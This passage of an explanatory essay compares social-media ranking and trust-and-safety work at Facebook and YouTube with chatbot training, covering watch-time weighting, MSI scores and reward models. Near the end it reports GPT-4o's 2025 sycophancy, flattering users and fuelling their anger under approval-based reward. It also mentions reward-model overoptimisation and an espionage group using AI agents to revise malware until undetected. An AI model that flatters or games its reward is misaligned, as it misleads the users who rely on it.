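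Appeals give a rough idea of how many bans are mistaken. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, which is about 11% of the appeals and 0.4% of the bans. The true error rate could be higher than 0.4%, because many people who are wrongly banned may never appeal.

### Threat reports

Both OpenAI and Anthropic publish accounts of the misuse they have stopped, as Meta has done since 2017. According to Meta's *Security*, the company has removed more than 200 hostile networks, taking down each one as a whole to make it harder for the operators to return. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company has disrupted over 40 networks since it began publishing these reports in February 2024.

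The reports take a similar form. For each case, they name or describe the people responsible, explain how those people worked, and list what the company did in response. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) divides each case under the headings actor, behaviour, completions (what the model produced) and impact. Analysts who moved from platforms to AI companies may have brought this format with them.

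Both kinds of company also put more emphasis on behaviour than on content. Meta removes influence operations because they use false identities to deceive, whatever opinions they promote. Meta argues that this approach still works when AI makes the content more convincing. For example, it removed more than 500,000 accounts and Pages that used AI-generated posts to find targets for gift-card fraud. The posts looked ordinary, but a few devices controlled a large number of the accounts.

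Meta and OpenAI differ more in their evidence on impact. Meta can count a network's audience on its own services. Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026) summarises a case in which 35 accounts posed as Americans, and about 79,400 accounts followed at least one of those on Instagram. OpenAI has to look for evidence on other companies' services. For its report *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), investigators searched X for text and images that two groups of ChatGPT users had generated. Most of the posts they found had received little or no response, and OpenAI put the campaign in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which rates how far an influence operation has spread.

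None of these reports shows how common misuse is. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes its cases as the most notable and novel ones, not typical examples. One case suggests that the adversarial cycle is speeding up. An espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its software and, if so, to revise it until it was no longer detected. This largely automated the work that once slowed attackers down in the mutate phase.

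### One person and one model

Stein and colleagues thought Facebook had two advantages over its attackers: feedback from users and knowledge of what was normal across the whole site. An AI company has much of the second advantage, since it can compare millions of accounts and notice, for instance, that several send nearly identical prompts. But it lacks most of the feedback about harm to others. Someone who received a scam message on Facebook could report it. When a scammer asks a chatbot to write the message, the scammer has no reason to report it, and the victim never sees the conversation.

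Chatbot accounts also lack most of the features that Deep Entity Classification uses. A chatbot account usually has no friends whose behaviour the company could examine, and its owner controls nearly everything it does. The remaining signals tend to be easier to change. The users in OpenAI's influence cases, for example, hid their location with virtual private networks.

A chatbot's operator also finds it harder to hide countermeasures from an attacker. Facebook could hide a phishing message from its target while still showing it to the sender, but a chatbot's user is both sender and recipient, and notices a refusal immediately. Meta saw people misusing its chatbot try one way after another to get round its refusals in a single session.

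One benefit of the lack of resharing is that misuse cannot spread from account to account through the chatbot the way phishing spread through Facebook. When harm builds up over weeks, as in a long-running scam, investigators may have time to gather evidence before they ban anyone. But the company has to stop any single answer that could be dangerous, because a later ban is little help.

AI companies can also see an operation's plans and internal paperwork, whereas social networks usually see only the resulting posts. A ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without that help.

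Such documents can be wrong or exaggerated. In one romance scam, the operators' messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either claim. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that some operators use different companies' models for different stages of their work, so the record may also be incomplete.

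## Human ratings in YouTube's recommendations

Most people can agree on what a fake account is, so Facebook could check whether its defences were working. YouTube, which Google owns, had the vaguer aim of recommending videos that viewers would find worth their time. It began by counting clicks. Later it added viewing time, viewers' survey answers and the judgements of paid raters, each partly to correct the faults of earlier measures.

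### From clicks to watch time

*On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), a history by YouTube, uses the example of a tennis fan to show the problem with counting clicks. The fan wants footage of a Wimbledon match and clicks on a video whose title and thumbnail promise highlights, but it shows someone in a bedroom talking about the match. The fan tries another video and gets the same result. A system that measures success by clicks would count both videos as successes, even though neither showed the footage the fan wanted.

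In March 2012, YouTube began choosing suggested videos by how long people spent watching, and views fell by 20%. That October, it announced the same change for search results. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012), YouTube reported that watch time had risen, which it took as a sign that people were happier with what they found. More viewing also meant more revenue for creators.

YouTube credited a video with both the time viewers spent watching it and the viewing that followed. Creators were already trying to exploit the new measure, some by making shorter videos so that more viewers would reach the end, and others by making longer ones to collect more minutes. YouTube warned that neither tactic was likely to work.

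### Predicting watch time

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) described a system built around this objective. As in Facebook's feed, a first pass narrowed the choice to a few hundred candidates. A neural network then ranked each video by how long the user would watch it, on average, if YouTube showed it to them. This average depends on how likely the user is to click and how long they would then watch.

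Predicting the time directly is awkward, because most suggestions lead to no viewing at all and a few lead to hours. The engineers instead adapted logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Applied to clicks, it estimates the odds of a click: the number of clicks divided by the number of showings without one. Covington and colleagues gave each click a weight equal to the time watched, and each showing without a click a weight of 1. The model then estimates

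odds = total time watched / number of showings without a click.

Suppose YouTube shows two videos 1,000 times each.

| | Misleading "highlights" | Real highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 40 | 20 |
| Average minutes watched per click | 1 | 6 |
| True average minutes per showing | 40/1,000 = 0.040 | 120/1,000 = 0.120 |
| Odds that the model learns | 40/960 = 0.042 | 120/980 = 0.122 |

Ranking by the weighted odds puts the real highlights above the misleading video, which would come first if YouTube ranked by clicks. The network outputs the logarithm of the odds, so YouTube exponentiates it to get a time.

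The odds come close to the true average only because clicks are rare. If viewers click on a share *p* of showings, the odds equal the true average divided by 1 − *p*. The blogger srome tested this on simulated data in *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression*. When one showing in a thousand led to a view, the model's estimate almost matched the true average, but when half did, the estimate was 12.6 and the true average was 6.3. The error favours videos that people click often, so where clicks are common the method partly goes back to rewarding clicks.

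### Asking viewers

Watch time also has faults. YouTube concedes in its own history that people sometimes stay up late watching random videos when they would rather have learned something. *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reports that critics inside and outside the company said the measure rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. A spokeswoman told Bergen and Shaw that YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it gauged from surveys, sharing, likes and dislikes.

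In YouTube's surveys, viewers rate a video from one to five stars. YouTube counts the time they spent watching it as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Few views come with a survey response, so YouTube trained a model to predict the missing responses. It checks the predictions against real responses that it keeps out of the training data.

Such predictions can be weak. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarised a day-long workshop whose 18 participants included staff from seven platforms. Five of the seven platforms already used surveys about individual items. One reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, so they explained roughly 4% of the variation. A model like this may still improve billions of recommendations on average, but it predicts poorly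 what one viewer thinks of one video.

Wording also affects the answers. Several participants found it hard to get anything but fours and fives on a five-point scale, and YouTube's rule would count all of those as valued. One YouTube survey therefore offered mostly superlatives, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding". Asking people whether a post makes them angry also gets different answers from asking whether it would make other people angry. A company can therefore try several wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies demoting what it already wanted to demote. Former Facebook employees have said the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers tracked its other measures of misinformation.

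Several platforms reported that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term user retention, though the workshop paper identifies no clear public evidence for this. There is better evidence that using surveys in ranking can change what people see. When Facebook added predicted answers to its "worth your time" question to the ranking of political posts, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test. Broad outcomes such as well-being and polarisation seldom change enough for an ordinary experiment to detect.

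Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested ranking by survey answers alone in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). They asked Twitter users which posts they wanted to see and re-sorted the posts accordingly. The re-sorted feeds contained less anger and less hostility towards political opponents, but might also reinforce echo chambers. Because the researchers re-sorted posts they had already collected, they could not tell whether people would use such a feed more or less.

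### Several objectives in one ranking

YouTube used surveys alongside watch time. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong et al., 2019) describes a ranking system that predicts both engagement, such as clicks and viewing time, and satisfaction, such as likes, ratings and dismissals. The system multiplies these predictions together, using weights that engineers set by hand. Setting the weights requires a judgement about what YouTube is for, because data alone cannot determine how many minutes of viewing a "like" is worth. According to a YouTube director cited by PPC Land, viewing time may matter more on a television, and a "like" more on a phone, where the button is easier to press.

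A single network that makes all these predictions can get worse at one while learning another. Zhao and colleagues gave theirs several small subnetworks, called experts, and trained it to combine them differently for each prediction. In a live test, a version with eight experts raised time spent on recommended videos by 0.45% and survey ratings by 3.07%. A conventional network that needed as much computation raised them by 0.1% and 1.89%, so more than half of the improvement in ratings may have come from using a larger network.

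The team also had to deal with position bias. People tend to click on whatever is at the top of a list, so a model trained on their clicks partly learns to repeat the ranking that produced them. Its recommendations then become training data for the next model. Zhao and colleagues split each prediction in two:

log-odds of a click = usefulness to the viewer + effect of position.

The main network estimates usefulness from the video, the viewer and the context. A much smaller network estimates the effect of position from the video's place in the list and the type of device. When the system ranks new videos, it treats position as missing, so that a video gets no credit for where an earlier ranking put it. This design raised engagement by 0.24% in live tests. Giving position directly to the main network as an input lowered engagement by 0.07%.

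### Paid ratings of borderline videos

None of these measures helps when viewers are pleased with a video that is false. YouTube acknowledges that someone may be very satisfied by a claim that the Earth is flat. Critics accuse the channel Red Ice TV of promoting white supremacy, yet Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, told Bergen and Shaw that its five latest videos had over 30 times more likes than dislikes. Viewers can also deliberately distort a score. Huge numbers of them disliked YouTube's own review of 2018 to protest its policies.

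In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples included phony miracle cures and false claims about the 9/11 attacks. People could still find these videos on YouTube through search or their subscriptions.

People outside the company provide the ratings. According to YouTube's *External evaluators and recommendations*, they train with the public guidelines Google uses for its search results and are separate from the reviewers who enforce YouTube's rules. They judge how authoritative a video is by considering whether it delivers what it promises, the expertise its subject requires, the speaker's reputation, and whether the video is satire. To decide whether it is borderline, they consider whether it is inaccurate, deceptive, intolerant or potentially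 harmful. According to YouGov, each video evaluated receives about nine opinions. Doctors advise on medical claims.

YouTube combines the answers into a score and trains a model to reproduce the raters' judgements, which lets it score every video on the site. The ranking system demotes any video the model classifies as borderline. For news and information, it also promotes videos with high authority scores. These scores can override clicks, watch time and survey responses.

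When YouTube demotes popular videos, any loss of viewing can be temporary. After an earlier change that demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% at three weeks but had recovered by three months. The workshop paper also describes a random group of Facebook users whose feeds used fewer quality measures. After a month they were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. An experiment lasting a few weeks could therefore have led either company to reject a change that later proved worthwhile.

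### What outsiders could check

By June 2019, watch time of borderline videos from recommendations had fallen by over 50% in the United States, according to YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate*. YouTube later reported a 70% drop, counting only recommendations from channels the viewer did not subscribe to. That figure excludes views from subscriptions, searches and links from other sites, and YouTube says borderline videos now get most of their views from sources other than these recommendations. If YouTube used the same model to demote the videos and to count them, the figure would also exclude any that the model failed to recognise.

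The remaining share is small, but YouTube is so large that the total amount may still be substantial. Tubefilter (2019) reported that borderline content made up a fraction of 1% of US watch time. YouTube aims to keep views of borderline content that come from recommendations below 0.5% of all views. YouTube's *You know what's cool?* reports that people watch a billion hours a day, so if they watched borderline videos for as long as other videos, 0.5% of views would be 5 million hours a day.

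Outsiders cannot check the 70% figure because they don't have YouTube's viewing records. According to Brookings, they have to rely on viewing histories donated by volunteers, which mix what people wanted with what YouTube suggested, or on software that collects recommendations automatically. *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid, 2020) used the automatic approach to track the suggestions that followed videos from more than a thousand news and information channels. Among these suggestions, conspiracy videos became much rarer after the announcement, then more common again, and ended about 40% below their starting level. This supports YouTube's claim that it cut such recommendations, but the study counted suggestions rather than viewing time and could not reproduce real users' personalised lists.

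Other audits tested whether YouTube leads people towards extremes. In a study of real users, which one of the study's researchers discussed with The Markup, recommendations became narrower and more extreme for about 3% of participants during the task. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) compared bots that copied real people's viewing with bots that followed only the recommendations. Following the recommendations led to less partisan viewing on average, especially for bots that started with heavily partisan histories. Both results fit YouTube's account of its system, but neither isolates the effect of the 2019 change, because the researchers had no comparable measurements from before it.

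### The same steps in training a chatbot

YouTube's model of borderline videos and OpenAI's reward model for InstructGPT both use a limited number of human judgements to predict how people would judge cases that nobody has reviewed.

| Step | YouTube's borderline videos | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the standard | Google's public rating guidelines | OpenAI's labelling guide |
| Collect judgements | Raters answer questions about one video | Contractors rank 4 to 9 answers to one prompt |
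| Generalise them | A model scores every video | A reward model scores new answers |
| Use the score | Demote existing videos | Adjust the model that writes the answers |

OpenAI's contractors had to weigh helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness in a single ranking. When they were producing training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first. For the final evaluation, it told them that truthfulness and harmlessness usually mattered more, and suggested they ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. YouTube scores satisfaction and quality separately, so it can change the balance between them without collecting new ratings.

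The last step differs most. YouTube's ranking can only choose among videos that people have already made, and creators who want a better score have to guess what will raise it. Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot itself, and can push it towards answers that the reward model overrates. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI study, found that training against the reward model improved the summaries at first, but after a certain point people liked them less even though the predicted score kept rising. OpenAI limits the problem by penalising a model for moving too far from its starting point.

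### Learning from comparisons

Using rankings instead of separate marks has a longer history in web search. In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), Thorsten Joachims, a computer scientist at Cornell University, argued that a click shows only that a result looked better than the alternatives the user saw, not that it is good. If someone skips the first two results and clicks the third, they probably preferred it to the other two. Joachims trained a model to give the preferred result in each pair a higher score, with the same kind of pairwise penalty that Google's ad filter later used. After training on a couple of hundred examples, his search engine outperformed Google for the group of users who had supplied the clicks.

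Burges and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to rank using gradient descent*, turned the difference between two scores into a probability:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*s*(A) − *s*(B)))),

where *s* is the model's score. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) used the same formula. People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a game and chose the better clip. A reward model learned from these choices, and the software practised until it scored well. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which it would be hard to write a scoring rule. InstructGPT applied the method to text. Ranking several answers at once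 gives many comparisons for little extra work, since 4 answers make 6 pairs and 9 make 36. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the reward model had to learn from many contradictory choices.

Christiano and colleagues trace the formula to statistical work from the 1950s, which they compare to chess ratings, and the training method to earlier research on robots and other software agents. On that evidence, the resemblance to search ranking could be coincidental. However, Stiennon and colleagues state that their reward modelling was developed in earlier work on learning to rank, and they cite Joachims's study of clicks. This is a documented link to web search, not to YouTube, and it may be credit given in hindsight, since OpenAI had been training reward models for three years by then.

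Zhao and colleagues also cite Burges, and they cite Joachims for showing that position distorts clicks. Zhao and colleagues decided against comparing videos in pairs because comparing many pairs for every request would take too much computation. A reward model avoids that computation because it learns from pairs but scores each answer on its own.

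## Engagement ranking at Facebook and flattery in ChatGPT

Engineers at YouTube and Facebook decided by hand how much each prediction should count in their rankings. Facebook's weights became public in 2021, after lawyers for Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave internal documents to Congress. According to the documents, Facebook adopted a new proxy metric in 2018 to encourage conversation between friends, and its researchers then found that the metric also rewarded anger. In April 2025, OpenAI changed the mix of signals it used to train ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter its users.

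Both cases are examples of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Comments may be a fair sign that people value a post, as long as nothing depends on them. Once a platform ranks posts by comments, it also promotes posts that attract comments for other reasons, such as starting an argument. Publishers then notice which posts do well and produce more like them.

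### The 2018 formula

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook fell during 2017. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that staff never worked out why and feared that people might eventually stop using the site.

In January 2018, Facebook announced that it would favour posts that got friends and relatives talking to each other. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) gave the example of a friend asking for advice or travel recommendations. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change as good for users' well-being and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. The company said less about its other motive, reversing the fall in comments.

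Facebook had already built a measure of these "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, in little more than a month at the end of 2017. According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, the company asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. It also studied experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. The weights therefore partly reflected what kept people posting, which may differ from what they found meaningful.

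At launch, a like was worth 1 point. An emoji reaction such as "love" or "angry", or a reshare without added text, was worth 5. A "significant" comment, message or reshare, which generally meant one with at least five different words, was worth 30. Metz gives 15 points for an RSVP to an event invitation, but Hagey and Horwitz give 30 for a significant one. Facebook then multiplied the total by a number based on how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

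These points apply to interactions that have already happened, whereas the feed ranks posts by predicted ones, using weights that Lada and colleagues do not give. With the launch weights, a simplified version of the score is

score = *m* × [*P*(like) + 5*P*(reaction) + 5*P*(plain reshare) + 30*P*(significant comment)],

where each *P* is the chance that the user will take that action and *m* is the multiplier for closeness. The real score had many other inputs.

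Suppose one of a user's friends posts a photo of a new puppy and another reshares an article attacking a political party. Both posts come from friends, so *m* is 1 for each.

| Action | Weight | Puppy: chance | Puppy: points | Article: chance | Article: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% | 0.20 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 4% | 0.20 | 6% | 0.30 |
| Plain reshare | 5 | 1% | 0.05 | 2% | 0.10 |
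| Significant comment | 30 | 1% | 0.30 | 3% | 0.90 |
| Total | | | 0.75 | | 1.35 |

The user is four times as likely to "like" the puppy post, but the article scores nearly twice as high, mainly because of the comments it will probably attract. The formula counts an insulting comment the same as a kind one. If the argument were between strangers, the article's score would drop to about 0.4 and the puppy post would rank first. The multiplier therefore gave some protection, but less when friends shared a stranger's post.

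Facebook changed its ranking weights several times. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) traces the changes for emoji reactions.

| Period | Like | "Love" and "sad" | "Angry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

With the September 2020 reaction weights and all other weights unchanged, the puppy post would score 0.63 and the article 1.05, so the article would still come first. Comments were a larger problem than reactions in this example, and they were easy to fake. Until the autumn 2020 changes, a comment containing only a full stop counted as much as 15 likes.

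Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that Merrill and Oremus single out anger when Facebook had given all five new emojis the same extra weight. "Angry" was also the least popular reaction, with 429 million clicks a week compared with 11 billion for "love". At equal weights, it contributed only about 4% as many points as "love". But angry reactions were concentrated on certain posts, and Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that these were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, abuse or low-quality news.

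### Warnings inside Facebook

In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive material was spreading furthest. One BuzzFeed post about white people had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while its articles on self-care and animals did poorly. BuzzFeed had lost traffic that year, so Peretti had a business reason to complain. But a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the problem extended to other popular publishers. A controversial subject could produce both the negative comments and the clicks, so this finding alone does not prove that the ranking was at fault.

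Political parties said they had changed what they published. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These accounts match the second part of Goodhart's law, in which people adapt to the measure, though a party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its own choices.

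The change succeeded by Facebook's main measures, slowing the fall in comments and mostly raising the number of daily users. Accounts conflict on time spent. Hagey and Horwitz report that it declined, while a 2019 research note that Metz cites reported an increase in time spent looking at the feed. But when Facebook surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many said their feeds had got worse.

Facebook's integrity staff proposed several remedies, including reducing "downstream MSI", a boost to a post's score when the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. Early tests showed that reducing this boost for political and health posts reduced false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then asked Zuckerberg about extending it to other subjects. According to Stepanov's notes, he was willing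 to test the idea but would not launch it if it materially reduced MSI. The metric had become a goal in itself, so a remedy that lowered it counted as a loss even if the lost comments were hostile.

Another fault was in how Facebook demoted some harmful posts. It halved their scores, which was enough for an average post with a few hundred points. In 2019, a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached as much as a billion, a score high enough to put a post at the top of the feed even after it was halved.

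After Facebook cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were just as active as before.

Facebook disputed the wider conclusions. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the integrity team existed to deal with this. A spokeswoman told Metz that the company had tested several versions of MSI before launch and the change was less drastic than it sounded, because the ranking had already used likes, comments and shares.

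### Does engagement ranking make people angrier?

The internal evidence leaves outside researchers to determine whether engagement ranking selects angrier posts than people want and whether seeing those posts makes people more hostile.

Milli and colleagues addressed the first question with an experiment on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the top ten tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order. The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings were spread), and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations.

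When asked if they wanted to see more tweets like the ones shown, users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the ranked political tweets lower, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with ranking turned on, so time spent was a poor guide to what people wanted from political posts. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and Twitter's formula differed from Facebook's. Even so, the study is good evidence that engagement ranking can favour hostile political posts that users say they do not want.

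Experiments on attitudes have produced weaker results. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta changed the Facebook and Instagram feeds of consenting users for three months. In one experiment, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), they replaced the ranked feed with one that put the newest posts first. Users who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time on the platforms than the average US user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. The chronological feed therefore cut time spent by about a fifth. On Facebook, it reduced uncivil posts by 43% but increased posts from untrustworthy sources by 68.8%. It had no significant effect on political polarisation.

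Other experiments in the project also changed what people saw without measurably changing their political attitudes:

- Removing reshared posts cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. It also left participants knowing less about the news.
- Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users.
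- *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports an experiment that cut posts from such sources by about 70%.

These results do not settle whether the 2018 change made Facebook more divisive. The experiments began on 24 September 2020, around the time that Facebook stopped giving points for "angry" reactions, so the ranked feed was no longer the one that had alarmed its staff. Meta also made 63 emergency changes to the feed around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, according to *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024). The paper estimates that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment. The comparison may therefore have made Facebook's usual ranking look better at limiting misinformation than it was.

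*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) quotes Michael Wagner, the academic whom the project appointed to observe it. Wagner called the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

An experiment that changes individual feeds also cannot undo what publishers have learned. If a Polish party has learned to attack its opponents more often, people with chronological feeds see those attacks too. Comparing them with people who have ranked feeds therefore misses this effect, which was one of the main concerns in Facebook's internal reports.

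Turning off a ranked feed may not reverse its effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 users of X, formerly Twitter, to a ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one shifted views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. One likely reason is that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing after switching to the chronological one. Neither switch affected hostility between supporters of the two parties.

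Researchers have had more success changing the ranking specifically to reduce hostility. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a language model to find posts on X that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes. They then moved those posts within the feeds of 1,256 participants for ten days. Showing fewer of them improved participants' feelings towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

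In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X. They followed 9,386 people for up to six months, using a browser extension that rearranged, removed or added posts. One ranking favoured posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and another also demoted insults and outrage. Together, the five narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points out of 100. This gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in recent decades, so the reduction equals roughly two and a half years of growth.

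The extension reduced active use by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants could still see the usual rankings on their phones, which may have weakened the effect.

### ChatGPT's April 2025 update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025. Within days, it was clear that the model had become sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes answers that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger or urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, some of whom relied on it for personal advice.

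OpenAI trained InstructGPT with one reward model, but by 2025 it scored each answer in training with several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added another signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal from user ratings and other changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

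As a simplified example, suppose someone asks ChatGPT to assess a poor business plan, and training compares an honest answer with a flattering one.

| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Reward from user feedback | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Combined, with 10% weight on feedback | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Combined, with 40% weight on feedback | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer scores higher once feedback has more than a third of the weight. OpenAI has not published its real weights, but the example shows why a signal that is useful at a low weight can do harm at a higher one. Several modest changes could also together cause a problem that none would cause alone, if each takes some weight away from the main reward.

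### Good test results and a bad release

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which run a model on prepared questions before release, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some felt its behaviour was slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy.

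None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk. The A/B test was also unlikely to reveal it, because its metrics were thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between pairs of answers, and how much people used ChatGPT. If people give flattering answers a thumbs-up, a flattering model will do well both in training and in the test meant to check it, and a larger test would only measure the same preference more precisely.

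OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision. On the evening of Sunday 27 April, it changed the standing instructions given to ChatGPT before each conversation, which removed much of the problem. The next day it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The fuller account that followed on 2 May announced new rules for releases:

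- Problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality can now stop a launch, even when the only evidence is indirect or comes from testers' impressions and the A/B results look good.
- The tests before launch include sycophancy.
- Some models go first to volunteers who agree to give direct feedback.
- OpenAI announces small updates too, along with their known limitations.

The first rule is the most far-reaching because it lets a tester's unease outweigh favourable experimental results. It still depends on managers taking that unease seriously, and the account does not specify how much concern is enough to stop a release. Developers can also run a new model on past conversations to look for changes in behaviour, as a later section describes.

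A developer can test for some kinds of sycophancy by asking a model factual questions twice, adding the user's mistaken opinion the second time, and counting how often the answer changes to match. Testing whether a model praises weak plans or encourages someone's anger is harder, because a person or another model has to judge how much praise or sympathy was appropriate. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reports that GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model that August, was less sycophantic, but gives no figure for the improvement.

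### When approval is a poor guide

Training on approval works best if people approve of what is good for them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) presents a mathematical model of what happens when they don't, which applies to both video feeds and chatbots. In the model, a user deliberately chooses whether to engage with something, but impulse determines how long they engage. The algorithm tries to maximise total engagement time.

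Suppose a chatbot can offer reassuring conversations, which last 30 minutes on average, or useful ones, which last 10. The user benefits more from the useful ones and always accepts them. If the user accepts every reassuring conversation as well, the algorithm will keep offering reassurance, because it brings three times as much engagement. It will prefer useful conversations only if

chance of accepting reassurance < 10/30,

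so the user has to turn down more than two-thirds of the reassuring conversations. Each refusal has a cost, since even a reassuring conversation is worth something. Users who care enough about later conversations will pay that cost and train the algorithm to serve them, while more impatient users get whatever holds their attention.

Shirali finds that users need much less patience if they can send a small, deliberate signal that they don't want something, such as an extra click. This remedy assumes that the click reflects the user's considered judgement. ChatGPT's thumbs-down button resembles such a signal, but people also use ChatGPT's feedback buttons to reward answers that please them in the moment, which is partly why the GPT-4o update went wrong. Surveys, which YouTube added to its ranking, are more likely to capture considered judgement, but only if people reflect before answering.

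### How far the two failures match

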